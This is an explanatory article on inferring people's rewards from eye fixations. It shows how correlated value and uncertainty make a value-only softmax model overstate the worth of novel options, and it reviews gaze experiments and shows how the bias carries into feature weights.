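# Inferring Rewards from Eye Fixations When Value and Uncertainty Are Correlated

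## What a fixation can reveal about preference and about uncertainty

Inferring rewards from eye fixations means estimating how much a person values each of several options from where, how often and how long that person looks. People look at things they like and also at things they do not yet know, so a long look at an unfamiliar product could have either cause. Suppose a shopper looks for several seconds at a coffee she has never tried, glances at her usual one, and chooses the usual one. She may have looked at the new coffee to find out what it was, but an observer who had only the record of her eye movements would probably guess that she wanted it.

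The difficulty is greater because, in real markets, how much people like a product is related to how well they know it, and not always in the way the coffee example suggests. In *Prior Information and Consumer Search*, Ursu, Erdem and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 342 people choosing among five smartphones, and recorded 78,275 fixations. A brand that a participant already owned drew about 27% of that participant's fixations, while other brands drew about 17% each, so the familiar product got more attention, the reverse of the coffee example. Participants also had a better than even chance of buying a brand they owned. But people tend to own brands they like, so these results don't show that familiarity itself draws the eyes. When a model leaves out one of two correlated causes, the effect of the missing cause shows up in the estimate for the other. When Ursu and colleagues dropped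 ownership and familiarity from their model, the estimated preference for well-known brands came out too high.

### What an eye-tracker records

A fixation is a period when the eyes rest on one spot between jumps. *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (Saran, Thomaz and colleagues, 2019) reports that fixations usually last 100 to 500 milliseconds. An eye-tracker uses cameras to measure the direction of gaze many times a second. Software groups neighbouring measurements into fixations and assigns each one to a region of the scene, such as one product on a shelf. An analyst can then compute dwell time (the total time spent looking at an option), the number of fixations on it, the number of returns to it, and which option got the first and the last look.

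These measures carry different information. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, had 30 people choose between two AI-generated pictures in 1,800 trials, a task modelled on how developers collect preference data for training AI systems. The location of the last fixation alone predicted the choice with 76% accuracy, while the first fixation did not predict it. Over a whole trial, the chosen picture got 2.30 seconds of dwell time and 10.7 fixations, against 2.13 seconds and 9.7 fixations for the rejected one. The difference was consistent across participants but small, and the pairs did not set a familiar favourite against a new option. Much of the last fixation's predictive power probably comes from the act of choosing, because gaze began to settle on the chosen picture only about a second before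 the key press.

### From looks to a reward estimate

The menu is the set of options in view. In the running example, the shopper's menu is three coffees.

| Item | Status | Value (V) | Uncertainty (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | familiar | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| B | novel | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| C | familiar | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Value is how rewarding an option is to the person. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021) point out in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* that she does not have direct access to this value, so only her estimated value, which is her current belief, can steer her eyes. For simplicity, we assume that her estimates in the table are correct. Uncertainty is how unsure she is of each estimate, measured in the same units as value.

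The observer sees neither column of numbers and has to work back from the looks. Inverse reinforcement learning is the general name for inferring rewards from behaviour, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, cast it as a problem in Bayesian statistics. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate set of rewards before seeing any looks. A likelihood gives the probability of the observed fixations if a given set of rewards were the true one. Multiplying the two and rescaling yields the posterior, the probability of each candidate after seeing the looks:

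P(rewards | fixations) ∝ P(fixations | rewards) × P(rewards)

Everything specific to gaze sits in the likelihood. The simplest one is the value-only model, also called a value-softmax:

P(look at i) = exp(βV_i) / Σ_j exp(βV_j)

The sum is over all the items on the menu, and the value weight β sets how strongly an item's value attracts fixations. At β = 0, fixations land at random, and as β grows, they concentrate on the item with the highest value. With β = 1, the three coffees should get about 51%, 31% and 19% of the fixations.

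Now suppose the observer knows the values of A and C, knows that β is 1, and considers 1.5 and 2.5 equally likely values for B. Six of ten fixations land on B. This pattern is 5.8 times as probable if B's value is 2.5 as it is if the value is 1.5, so the posterior probability of 2.5 rises from 50% to 85%. The inference is correct if the likelihood is correct. But the true value in the table is 1.5, and the calculation doesn't account for B being new to the shopper.

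The value-only model implicitly assumes that, once β is fixed, differences in value explain all systematic differences in looking. If some looks at B came from information-seeking (looking in order to learn), the model can account for them only through B's value. The error will not show up as a poor fit. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) includes, in a more general form, the result that the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities is itself a reward that reproduces them. So on a single menu, if each item has its own free value, the value-only model can match any shares of looks exactly, whatever produced them.

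The formula also treats each fixation as an independent draw. In the smartphone data, more than 40% of the average person's fixations were on the same feature of the same phone as the previous fixation, so ten fixations may well contain less evidence than ten independent draws would.

It is also odd to treat a look as though it earned the value of the thing looked at. The shopper is rewarded only later, when she drinks what she chose, so looking at coffee helps her only by improving that choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that many methods in the field tacitly assume a myopic agent, one who acts for immediate reward alone. That is a strong assumption for gaze, since people often look at an unfamiliar option to make a better choice later.

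Rewards can still be learned from gaze, and some existing systems do this. Saran and colleagues put fixation times into the prior when they taught a robot where to place a ladle, favouring rewards that gave more weight to the objects the teacher had looked at longer. The teachers were following an instruction and the objects were in plain view, so they had little reason to look around out of curiosity. Sometimes the inferred reward is not a preference at all. *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) fitted a reward function to about 300,000 fixations by people searching photographs for a named kind of object. That function captured whatever guided the search, not how much the participants liked the objects.

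### Uncertainty, novelty, ambiguity and risk

Researchers use "uncertainty" for several things that affect gaze differently, and their terms are inconsistent. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) illustrates the main distinction with a bakery's croissants. Risk is the variation in the croissants from day to day, which remains however many one eats. Estimation uncertainty is a person's doubt about how good the croissants are on average, which shrinks with experience. U stands for estimation uncertainty, expressed as the standard deviation of the person's belief about an option's value. The distinction matters for gaze because more looking can reduce U but not risk, so a shopper who knows that a brand of coffee is erratic has no reason to keep studying the packet.

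Ambiguity is close to estimation uncertainty. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, use both terms for the state in which payoff probabilities are unknown and a person has to estimate them. Research on gambles usually calls a bet risky if its odds are stated, and ambiguous if its possible prizes are known but its odds are not; *Age differences in the neural basis of decision-making under uncertainty* uses this distinction. An ambiguous option is therefore one whose value or odds the person knows poorly, however often she has seen it. *Risk and Ambiguity in Information Seeking* equates ambiguity with "unexpected uncertainty", but Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts reserve that phrase for sudden changes in the odds.

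A novel option is one the person has rarely or never met. Novel options are nearly always uncertain, but a familiar option can be uncertain too. In *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023) give the example of buying a familiar toy for somebody else without knowing its value to them. Their experiment separated novelty from uncertainty using hiding places for coins. Each round had two old hiding places and one new one, but the chance of finding a coin had been reset for all three, so all were equally uncertain at the start. When two options had nearly equal expected value, the 122 participants, aged 8 to 27, picked the more novel one 58.7% of the time and the more uncertain one only 46.2% of the time.

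Those are choices, and where a subject looks need not match what it chooses. *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes* reports that two monkeys looked first mostly at a novel picture in trials where they did not prefer to choose it. Still, the coin experiment shows that a learner cannot safely use "new" as a stand-in for "uncertain", because the two can have opposite effects on people's choices.

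### How looking reduces uncertainty

To say how much a look reduces uncertainty one needs a model of belief. The standard choice is Gaussian. Callaway and colleagues describe a person's belief about each item as a bell curve with a mean, the estimated value, and a standard deviation, U. Looking at an item yields noisy samples of its true value. Write σ for the standard deviation of the noise and x for one sample. The belief about the item in view then changes as follows, and beliefs about the other items stay put:

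1/U_new² = 1/U_old² + 1/σ²

V_new = V_old + K(x − V_old), where K = U_old² / (U_old² + σ²)

The quantity 1/U² is the precision of the belief. Each sample raises it by the same amount, 1/σ², whatever the sample's value. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and sample noise of 2, precision starts at 1 and rises by a quarter with each sample. After 4 samples it is 2, and U has fallen to 0.71. After 12 it is 4, and U is 0.5. Early samples reduce U the most, so reaching 0.2, the figure for the familiar coffees, takes 96 samples.

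The second equation explains why the same look is worth more on B than on A. Suppose a sample comes in 2 units above the current estimate. For B, K is 0.2, so the estimate moves from 1.5 to 1.9. For A, the shopper's usual coffee, K is about 0.01, so the estimate moves only from 2.0 to 2.02. People learn in roughly this way, according to the studies that Bruckner and colleagues review, revising their estimates more when those estimates rest on little experience. They also have to relearn some of what they knew when the world changes, as when a bakery hires a new chef, so U can rise again for an option that was once well known.

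Callaway and colleagues assumed that people take one sample per 100 milliseconds of looking, so an ordinary fixation contains a few samples. When they fitted their model to choices between snack foods, they estimated the noise in each sample at 2.6 times the spread of values among the snacks. With that much noise, halving the initial uncertainty about a snack takes about 20 samples, or two seconds of looking. This figure depends on their model being right, but it suggests that U can change appreciably within a single decision, and that treating it as fixed for the whole trial is an approximation.

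### What it means to recover a reward

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would determine it. Reward is never completely identifiable. If we add 10 to the value of every coffee, the value-only model predicts exactly the same fixations, because the factor exp(10β) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The fixation shares also provide too few numbers to determine the three values, since the three shares must add up to 100% and only two of them are independent.

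The scale is lost as well, for a different reason. The formula multiplies each value by β, so values of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 with β = 1 predict the same looks as values of 4, 3 and 2 with β = 0.5. An observer who knew β in advance could recover the scale, because adding a constant to every value is the only change that leaves a softmax the same, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. With gaze, nobody knows β in advance. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares the choice of scale to counting in dollars or in cents, and suggests setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. The coffees then become 1, 0.5 and 0. An observer can still tell their order and that B lies halfway between the other two, but not whether the shopper likes any of them or how much she cares compared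 with the next shopper.

An observer can infer less about the reward when behaviour runs over several steps, each affecting the next, as in a sequence of looks that ends in a choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the result that many different rewards fit the data from one such setting equally well, however rich the data, because the observer can trade immediate reward against reward expected later. Cao and colleagues prove that one can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the same agent in sufficiently different environments, though they assume that the degree of randomness in its behaviour is known.

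Amin and Singh call the loss of shift and scale representational unidentifiability. They regard it as superficial because the rewards express the same incentives in different units. They contrast it with experimental unidentifiability, in which two rewards differ but the observed situation does not reveal the difference. Confusing curiosity with liking is a problem of the experimental kind. For example, one shopper might value B at 1.5 and look more at products she does not know, while another values B at 2.5 and looks according to value alone. They can divide their looks across this shelf in the same proportions, even though the first will buy A and the second will buy B.

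## How strongly value and uncertainty each draw the eyes

Those two shoppers differ in their uncertainty weight γ, which is how strongly an option's uncertainty raises the chance of a fixation on it when its value is held fixed. If γ is zero for the people and task being studied, adding an uncertainty term to the value-only model only makes its estimates noisier. If γ is above zero, the value-only model will overstate the value of unfamiliar options. So anyone building a learner needs to know whether uncertainty attracts gaze in the situations it will face. Experiments have produced different results on this, and differences between their tasks explain a good part of the disagreement.

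### First looks at new and familiar pictures

In one experiment, two monkeys' gaze clearly diverged from their preferences. Cavanagh and colleagues, in *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes*, recorded the monkeys' eye movements over 21,167 choices between two pictures. Each picture stood for an amount of reward or a probability of reward. The monkeys had seen some of the pictures more than 100 times before testing began, and had first seen the others that day, in ten training trials per picture. They could look freely and chose by moving a joystick.

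The first look came at a median of 169 milliseconds after the pictures appeared for one monkey and 137 milliseconds for the other. It usually landed on the more valuable picture, so the monkeys must have judged the pictures to some extent with their peripheral vision. This effect of value was stronger for the pictures they knew well (P < 10⁻¹⁰ in each monkey). When a familiar picture appeared beside a new one, the first look favoured the new one (P < 10⁻¹⁰ in each monkey), but one monkey chose the familiar picture slightly more often (P = 0.0146) and the other had no significant preference in its choices (P = 0.0974).

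When the monkeys looked at only one picture, they were more likely to choose it, even after the researchers controlled for the values of both. The monkeys' tendency to look at new pictures could therefore have made them choose those pictures more often. It apparently did not, because they could also judge the other picture without looking directly at it, or look at it second.

This novelty bias is hard to describe as a positive γ if U is the standard deviation of a belief about value. A session averaged about 600 choices, so by the end the monkeys had seen each new picture dozens of times, and U should have fallen a lot. They also chose well between new pictures from early in the session. Yet the bias towards new pictures hardly changed over a session, which looks more like an effect of novelty than of uncertainty about value. The researchers offer another explanation: the monkeys never became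 as good at judging the new pictures in peripheral vision as they were with the old ones, so looking directly at them stayed useful. If so, uncertainty does matter, but the relevant uncertainty is what remains just before the look, which a count of past trials would not measure.

The weight on value, β, was also lower for unfamiliar options. At the start of a session, value had almost no influence on the monkeys' first looks between two new pictures. Its influence grew with experience and became reliable after they had encountered each picture about 20 times. Cavanagh and colleagues think this may be why several studies of people found no effect of value on the first look, since those studies used large sets of items that the participants had rarely seen. The same explanation could apply to the AI-generated pictures that Papadopoulos and colleagues used, where the first fixation did not predict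 the choice. A learner that applies one β to first looks at both old and new options will be wrong about the new ones, even if uncertainty itself does not draw the eyes.

### Looking at options while learning about them

When people learn the value of several options by trial and error, both value and uncertainty seem to influence where they look. Stojić, Orquin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in learning, choice and visual fixation*, tracked gaze during a multi-armed bandit, a task in which participants repeatedly choose among several options and learn from the payoffs. They estimated each participant's beliefs on each trial with an approximate Kalman filter. In its simplest form, a Kalman filter uses the same two equations that updated the shopper's beliefs about coffee, with each payoff as one sample.

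Estimated value and estimation uncertainty both influenced what participants looked at before choosing and which option they chose. What they looked at also influenced their choice. In the monkey experiment, by contrast, new pictures attracted looks but not choices. If uncertainty affects choices too, an analyst can't correct a gaze-based estimate just by comparing it with what people chose, because some choices were probably exploratory.

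In an ordinary bandit, people learn an option's payoff only by choosing it, not by looking at it, so the looks at uncertain options were probably part of deciding whether to try them. Bandits also may not cleanly separate the effects of value and uncertainty. People tend to choose options they think are good, so the options they remain unsure about are often ones they think are poor. The estimated weight on each quantity then depends on how well the learning model has captured the other.

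In *Variability and Accessibility of Information Guide Gaze Dynamics in Decision-Making*, Lee, Tsetsos and colleagues (2024) had participants watch two streams of numbers, one on each side of a screen, and decide which came from the distribution with the higher mean. The numbers changed three times a second and were small enough that participants had to look straight at a stream to read it. The researchers varied the mean and variability of each stream. They also varied what they call accessibility by replacing some numbers with meaningless pairs of letters.

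Variability and missing numbers both slow down learning. By the precision formula, if the standard deviation of a stream doubles, the viewer needs four times as many numbers to become just as sure of its mean. If letters replace half of the numbers, she needs to watch twice as long. A viewer who wants to be equally sure about both streams should therefore spend more time on the less informative one.

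Participants looked more at streams with lower accessibility (fewer readable numbers) and, to a lesser extent, at streams with higher values. Within a trial, variability and accessibility drove the early fixations, and value and accessibility drove the late ones. Participants were more likely to choose the stream with more readable numbers, so missing numbers had opposite effects on gaze and choice. An observer who took long looks as a sign of preference would have wrongly inferred that participants preferred streams with more missing numbers.

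### Shock learning, where uncertainty had no effect

Wise, Michely and colleagues (2019), in *A computational account of threat-related attentional bias*, found an effect of value on where people looked but no effect of uncertainty. In their experiment, 65 people learned how likely each of two pictures was to bring a mild electric shock. The two probabilities changed independently over time. On each trial, participants rated both probabilities, saw the pictures again for a second or two, and then saw both outcomes at once. A square around a picture meant a shock was coming, and a circle meant no shock. Value and uncertainty were almost uncorrelated on average, so the design is unusually good for separating their effects.

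Before the outcomes appeared, participants looked longer at the picture they thought more likely to bring a shock. With both predictors standardized, the coefficient was 0.13 for value (95% interval 0.11 to 0.17) and −0.004 for uncertainty (95% interval −0.04 to 0.03). The interval for uncertainty is narrow enough to be informative, since even its ends are less than a third the size of the effect of value. A model without uncertainty also fitted better after the researchers accounted for model complexity.

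"Value" here means the probability of a shock, so participants looked longest at the pictures they had most reason to dislike, and β was negative in terms of reward. A value-only model that assumed a positive β would have wrongly implied that participants liked the shocks. Strong feelings, whether positive or negative, can attract gaze, and adding an uncertainty term would not correct this error.

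Gaze also influenced estimated value. When participants had looked longer at a picture while its outcome was on the screen, they overestimated its shock probability slightly more on the next trial. In the best-fitting learning model, looking at a picture simply raised its estimated shock probability. Gaze is therefore partly a cause of the beliefs that an observer is trying to infer from it.

Before the outcomes appeared, participants had nothing to gain by looking at the more uncertain picture. They already knew the pictures from the rating screen, both outcomes were about to appear regardless of where they looked, and no action could prevent a shock. Someone who looked only to learn would have had no reason to favour either picture. We would therefore expect a γ near zero even from a person who is curious in other settings, which limits what we can infer about γ from the null result for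 uncertainty.

The uncertainty that participants had carried into the trial still had no effect on their looking after the outcomes appeared (−0.004 again). This is harder to explain, because there was now something to see. The outcomes stayed up for two to five seconds, which is long enough for several looks at each picture, and people can probably tell a square from a circle without looking straight at it. Participants may therefore have had little need to give priority to the more uncertain picture, as one might have expected them to do if their time to update their estimates was as limited as Wise and colleagues stress. They did look longer at a picture when its outcome differed more from what they had expected, though the coefficient for the squared error was small, at 0.03. Stojić and colleagues found something similar in their bandit task, where the absolute size of the prediction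 error determined how long people looked at the payoff they had received.

The measure of uncertainty matters here as well. The researchers modelled each participant as keeping two fading tallies for each picture, A for shocks and B for the absence of shocks. If μ is the estimated shock probability, A / (A + B), then the uncertainty U is given by:

U² = μ(1 − μ) / (A + B + 1)

Both pictures appeared on every trial, so they were always equally familiar. Because old evidence fades as new evidence arrives, A + B soon stops growing. After that, U depends largely on how close the estimated probability is to one half, and partly on which outcomes came most recently. If A + B is 9, U is about 0.16 for a picture with an estimated shock probability of 50%, and 0.09 for one at 10%. That range is modest compared with the difference in uncertainty between a coffee the shopper drinks every day and one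 she has never tasted. The experiment is good evidence that differences of this size did not attract gaze when looking was useless, but much weaker evidence about what happens when one of the options is new.

### Variable rewards attract gaze even when looking is costly

In *Uncertainty-Modulated Attentional Capture*, Pearson, Chong and colleagues (2024) found that people look at uncertain items even when looking costs them money and teaches them nothing, so the usefulness of a look is not all that matters. Participants earned points by moving their eyes as fast as possible to a diamond among circles. One circle was coloured, and its colour signalled how many points were available on that trial. Participants did not need to look at the coloured circle, and doing so delayed the response that earned the points.

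In an experiment with 31 students, circles of one colour were worth either 0 or 100 points with equal probability, circles of another were worth 40 or 60, and circles of a third were always worth 50. All three colours averaged 50 points. The students looked at the 0-or-100 circle more often than at the 40-or-60 circle, and the mean difference was 0.71 times its standard deviation across participants (p = .001). They also looked at the 0-or-100 circle more often when the two appeared together.

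A second experiment, with 36 students, compared the effects of value and variability. The researchers replaced the 40-or-60 colour with one that signalled 80 or 90 points. The students knew this colour was better: they estimated its value as higher and tended to prefer it when they had to choose. They still looked more often at the 0-or-100 circle (0.53 standard deviations, p = .009), and they did not look at the 80-or-90 circle more often than at the one that always meant 50. A value-only model fitted to these looks would have ranked the 0-or-100 colour above a colour worth 35 points more on average.

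The researchers ran a third experiment to test whether the students were savouring the chance of winning 100 points, the largest prize in the task, rather than responding to variability. Colours of high and low variability signalled this prize equally often, and the more variable colour still drew more looks.

However, the spread between 0 and 100 is risk, not U. The two are hard to separate because a person who sees two colours equally often will be less sure of the average value of the more variable one. In the first experiment, each colour appeared alone on 208 trials. For someone who weighs all past outcomes equally, the standard deviation of the belief about the average after ten trials would be about 16 points for the 0-or-100 colour and 3 points for the 40-or-60 colour, falling to about 3.5 and 0.7 points by the end. Estimation uncertainty could therefore have contributed early on,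 but it was small well before the task ended. Pearson and colleagues suggest that the eyes go to unpredictable things because studying them usually helps people predict better later, and that the students could not know there was nothing more to learn in this task. If they are right, a learner will encounter looks that resemble information-seeking where no information is available.

Uncertainty can also affect how long people look at something. In a similar search task, *Reward Draws the Eye, Uncertainty Holds the Eye* reports that when people looked at a distracting colour, they looked longer at one that signalled reward only some of the time than at one that reliably signalled a low or a high reward. An analysis of fixation counts would miss an effect that appeared only in durations, and γ may differ depending on whether an analyst uses counts or durations.

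In other tasks, uncertainty makes people look more at everything. Walker, Luque and colleagues (2019), in *The role of uncertainty in attentional and choice exploration*, had 44 students look at two cards on each trial and then bet "up" or "down". One card showed which bet was better and the other was irrelevant. For half the students, the better bet always paid 15 points and the worse one 10. For the other half, the payoffs had the same averages but varied, from 9 to 21 points for the better bet and from 4 to 16 for the worse one. The group with variable payoffs spent a larger share of each trial looking at the cards (F(1,38) = 12.01, p = .001), and the gap between the groups widened over the task. That group also kept looking at the irrelevant card, which the other group learned largely to ignore.

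This is good evidence that uncertainty increases looking, but it does not give a value for γ. The cards were clues, not options the students could choose. Also, if uncertainty raises the attraction of every item on a menu by the same amount, the increase cancels out of a softmax. γ can bias an estimate of reward only if uncertainty changes how looks are divided among the options.

### Why the results disagree

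The studies used the word "uncertainty" for different quantities, and they differed in what a participant could gain by looking.

| Study | What made an item uncertain | What looking could gain | Effect on gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavanagh and colleagues | The monkey had first met it that day | A better judgement of the picture before choosing | More first looks at new pictures |
| Stojić and colleagues | Few or uninformative past payoffs | Probably a decision about whether to try the option | Uncertainty influenced looks before choice |
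| Lee and colleagues | Variable or missing numbers | Direct evidence for the choice | Variability mattered early, missing numbers throughout |
| Wise and colleagues | A wide spread in the estimated shock probability | Nothing before the outcome appeared | None |
| Pearson and colleagues | Variable rewards | Nothing, and a look cost time | More looks at variable colours |
| Walker and colleagues | Variable payoffs from every bet | Possibly better predictions | Longer looks at all cards |

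How useful it is to look explains much of the pattern. Uncertainty affected gaze in the tasks where attending to an option could improve a choice, but not in the shock task, where there was no choice to improve. This fits Callaway and colleagues' argument that people look where another look is most likely to improve the coming choice. The coloured circles are the exception, and suggest that part of uncertainty's effect on gaze is a habit that persists even when looking isn't useful, at least for rewards that vary widely.

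The influences on gaze also change during a trial. Lee and colleagues found that the influence of variability gave way to that of value as a decision went on, as would be expected if people first find out what the options are and then concentrate on the best one. In the data of Papadopoulos and colleagues, gaze settled on the chosen picture only in the last second or so. During feedback after the choice, surprise becomes the main influence. A single γ fitted to a whole trial will therefore average over periods when uncertainty matters a great deal and periods when it hardly matters, and it will change with the length of the trial. But uncertainty does not always affect early looks. In the shock task, neither uncertainty nor value affected where the first look went.

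It is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from comparing monkeys with people. The monkeys had far more practice than human participants usually get, and they rarely looked more than twice before choosing. None of these experiments ran the same task in both species, so differences between species can't be separated from differences in training and display. The monkey results are strong evidence that a brain can direct gaze to new things without preferring them, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect in a person looking at a shelf.

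The sign of γ could even depend on how uncertainty is measured, since novelty and uncertainty had opposite effects on choices in the coin experiment of Nussenbaum and colleagues. If gaze behaves similarly, an analyst who measures uncertainty by newness will estimate a positive γ, while one who uses the standard deviation of belief may estimate a negative γ from the same people. Letting γ take either sign is safer than assuming that uncertainty always attracts gaze.

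People also differ. The margin of 0.71 that Pearson and colleagues found is the average effect divided by its standard deviation across participants. If the individual effects follow a bell curve, about 24% of the students looked less at the more variable colour. Some of the variation between participants is measurement noise, so the true share is probably smaller, but a γ that is right for the group can still be wrong for a particular user. Similarly, the narrow interval around Wise and colleagues' null result describes the average participant, so some people may look towards uncertainty and others away from it.

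So γ depends on the person and the task, and a builder cannot take it from the literature as a constant of human vision. The published figures are not in usable units anyway, since neither a standardised coefficient nor a difference in standard deviations shows how many units of value attract as much looking as one unit of uncertainty. A builder has to estimate γ from data on the task itself, ideally separately for each person. Leaving γ out is defensible where looking can't inform any choice and all the options are equally familiar, as in the shock task before the outcomes appeared. But the shopper is about to make a choice, can learn about the new coffee by reading the packet, and knows two of the three coffees well, so a model of her gaze needs an uncertainty term.

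## How far a value-only model overstates the reward of novel and ambiguous options

Leaving the uncertainty term out of a model of the shopper's gaze produces an error that we can calculate exactly. Suppose her looks follow an additive model, in which every fixation responds to a weighted sum of value and uncertainty:

P(look at i) ∝ exp(βV_i + γU_i)

An analyst who ignores uncertainty fits P(look at i) ∝ exp(βR_i) instead, where R_i is the reward that the fit assigns to option i. On a single menu this fit matches the shares of looks exactly, so the logarithm of the ratio between two options' shares has to be the same under both formulas. Setting the two equal and dividing by β gives:

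R_i − R_j = (V_i − V_j) + (γ/β)(U_i − U_j)

The fitted difference in reward is the true difference plus an inflation term. The ratio γ/β is the number of units of value that attract as much looking as one unit of uncertainty.

For the three coffees, let β = 1 and γ = 1.5. The value of γ is a round number chosen for illustration, not an experimental estimate.

| Item | βV + γU | Share of looks | True value above C | Fitted reward above C |
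|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | 2.3 | 30% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B (novel) | 3.0 | 60% | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| C (familiar) | 1.3 | 11% | 0 | 0 |

A and C are equally uncertain, so the fit gets the gap between them right. But it puts B 1.7 above C, when the true lead is 0.5, and 0.7 above A, when B is truly 0.5 below. The fit ranks B above A whenever the exchange rate γ exceeds 0.625 (the 0.5 gap in value divided by the 0.8 gap in uncertainty), so even a γ somewhat less than half as large would still reverse their order.

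If the analyst rescales the rewards to run from 0 to 1, B scores 1, and A scores 0.59 when it should score 1. The error comes from looks at B, but it also lowers the score of A, the coffee the shopper knows well and likes best.

The formula has a term for uncertainty but none for novelty. A coffee that the shopper has walked past for years without tasting is ambiguous but not novel, and if its U is 1.0, the fit overstates its reward as much as B's. If novelty itself attracts her gaze, a measure of novelty must replace U in the formula, and the fit then does not overstate the ambiguous coffee's reward.

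The error disappears when all the options are equally uncertain, however large γ is. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024) came close to this case in *Gazing at Rewards*. They told 15 people what each kind of target was worth, tested them until they knew the values, and then had them collect targets from a crowded display. The participants looked towards regions with higher average rewards and looked longer at the more valuable targets. An analyst could infer value from those fixations with little risk of this error, but would rarely need to, because the experimenters had set the values.

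### Why more fixations don't help

Suppose the analyst has 1,000 fixations on these coffees, pooled from many shoppers with the same tastes and the same lack of experience with B. About 596 land on B and 109 on C. The standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is √(1/596 + 1/109), or 0.10, so the 95% interval for B's lead over C is 1.7 ± 0.2, which is far above the true lead of 0.5. With 20 fixations, the interval would run from about 0.3 to 3.1 and include the true lead, but with 100 it would run from about 1.1 to 2.3 and exclude it.

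A Bayesian observer makes the same error. The observer in the first section knew the values of A and C and considered 1.5 and 2.5 equally likely for B. B's true value is 1.5, but if the looks fall in the proportions in the table, each one multiplies the odds in favour of 2.5 by about 1.19 on average. After 100 looks, those odds are about 28 million to one.

Posteriors generally behave this way when the model is wrong. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that the posterior concentrates near the points in the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This divergence measures how poorly one distribution approximates another, and statisticians call the parameter at a point of smallest divergence pseudo-true. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives a simple example, equivalent to tossing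 a coin that lands heads 60% of the time when the model allows only 20% or 80%. The posterior converges on 80% exponentially fast, though it takes more tosses to start converging than it would if 80% were correct.

Checking the tosses against the 80% model would show that it fits badly. A similar check would not reveal the error in the gaze model, because if B can take any value, the pseudo-true value is 2.7, which fits the looks perfectly. In effect, the analyst has correctly measured how strongly each coffee attracts the eyes but has mislabelled the result as reward.

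The width of the interval may also be wrong. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that under a misspecified model, the coverage of a Bayesian interval can be arbitrarily far from its nominal level. With gaze, an obvious reason is that successive fixations are not independent, as the smartphone data showed. If each look has a 40% chance of staying on the same option and otherwise follows the additive model, the interval of ± 0.2 should be about ± 0.3. An analyst should make this correction, but 0.5 would still lie far outside the interval.

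Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, prove a related result for choices. They estimate the payoffs of a bandit task from the choices of an algorithm that is still learning them. One natural estimate uses only how often the algorithm chose each option, since it abandons bad options sooner. The error in this estimate does not shrink as the record of choices grows. Modelling the algorithm's exploration rule gives estimates that do converge on the true payoffs. The proofs cover particular algorithms, not human gaze, but they suggest that an analyst who counts looks without modelling exploration should not expect a longer recording to help.

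So the error comes more from the analyst's assumption than from the shopper's curiosity. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this in simulation by inferring rewards from agents with various biases. Wrongly assuming the standard softmax model reduced the accuracy of the inferred rewards much more than the biases did when the learner knew about them.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward when behaviour unfolds over many steps. On a single menu, the error grows only in proportion to the exchange rate γ/β, so halving that rate halves the inflation.

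Because of that proportionality, an analyst can bound the answer without estimating γ. If all we know is that γ/β lies between 0 and 2, then B's true lead over C lies between 0.1 and 1.7, and its lead over A lies between −0.9 and 0.7. More fixations would make the endpoints more precise but wouldn't narrow the ranges. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026), which studies a class of models common in economics, explains why ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't produce ranges like these. The posterior settles on the pseudo-true value only if the analyst keeps assuming that the misspecification is as small as possible, even after the data have shown that the model is badly wrong.

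### How the error gets into feature weights

Learners that have to score many products usually build reward from features, such as price, roast or origin, and estimate a weight for each. The inflation then attaches to features instead of individual products. Suppose the true value of a coffee is a weighted sum of its features x_k with weights w_k, and that the best linear prediction of its uncertainty from the same features has coefficients d_k. Substituting both into the inflation formula gives:

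fitted weight on feature k = w_k + (γ/β)d_k

Suppose a single-origin label adds 0.3 to a coffee's value, and the shopper is on average 0.4 more uncertain about single-origin coffees than about blends. With an exchange rate of 1.5, the fitted weight on the label is 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.9, three times the true weight. The model therefore overstates the value of every single-origin coffee, even one she drinks daily, by 0.6 relative to a blend with the same other features. A sticker reading "new recipe" could get a large positive weight even if she doesn't care about it.

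Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that in linear regression the bias exactly equals the effect of the omitted variable on the outcome times the slope from regressing the omitted variable on the included one. With several features in the model, that slope holds the other features fixed. Adding price to the model can therefore reduce the error in the weight on origin but create one in the weight on price, if expensive coffees are the ones the shopper hasn't tried.

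The identity applies exactly to gaze if the analyst runs a linear regression on the log-odds of looking. It is approximate for a fitted softmax or logistic model, because features never predict uncertainty perfectly. *Logistic regression models for aggregated data* (2019) derives the approximation by treating a binary outcome as the sign of a hidden score with random noise added. The part of the omitted variable (here, uncertainty) that the features can't predict becomes extra noise, which makes behaviour look less sensitive to every feature and so shrinks the fitted weights.

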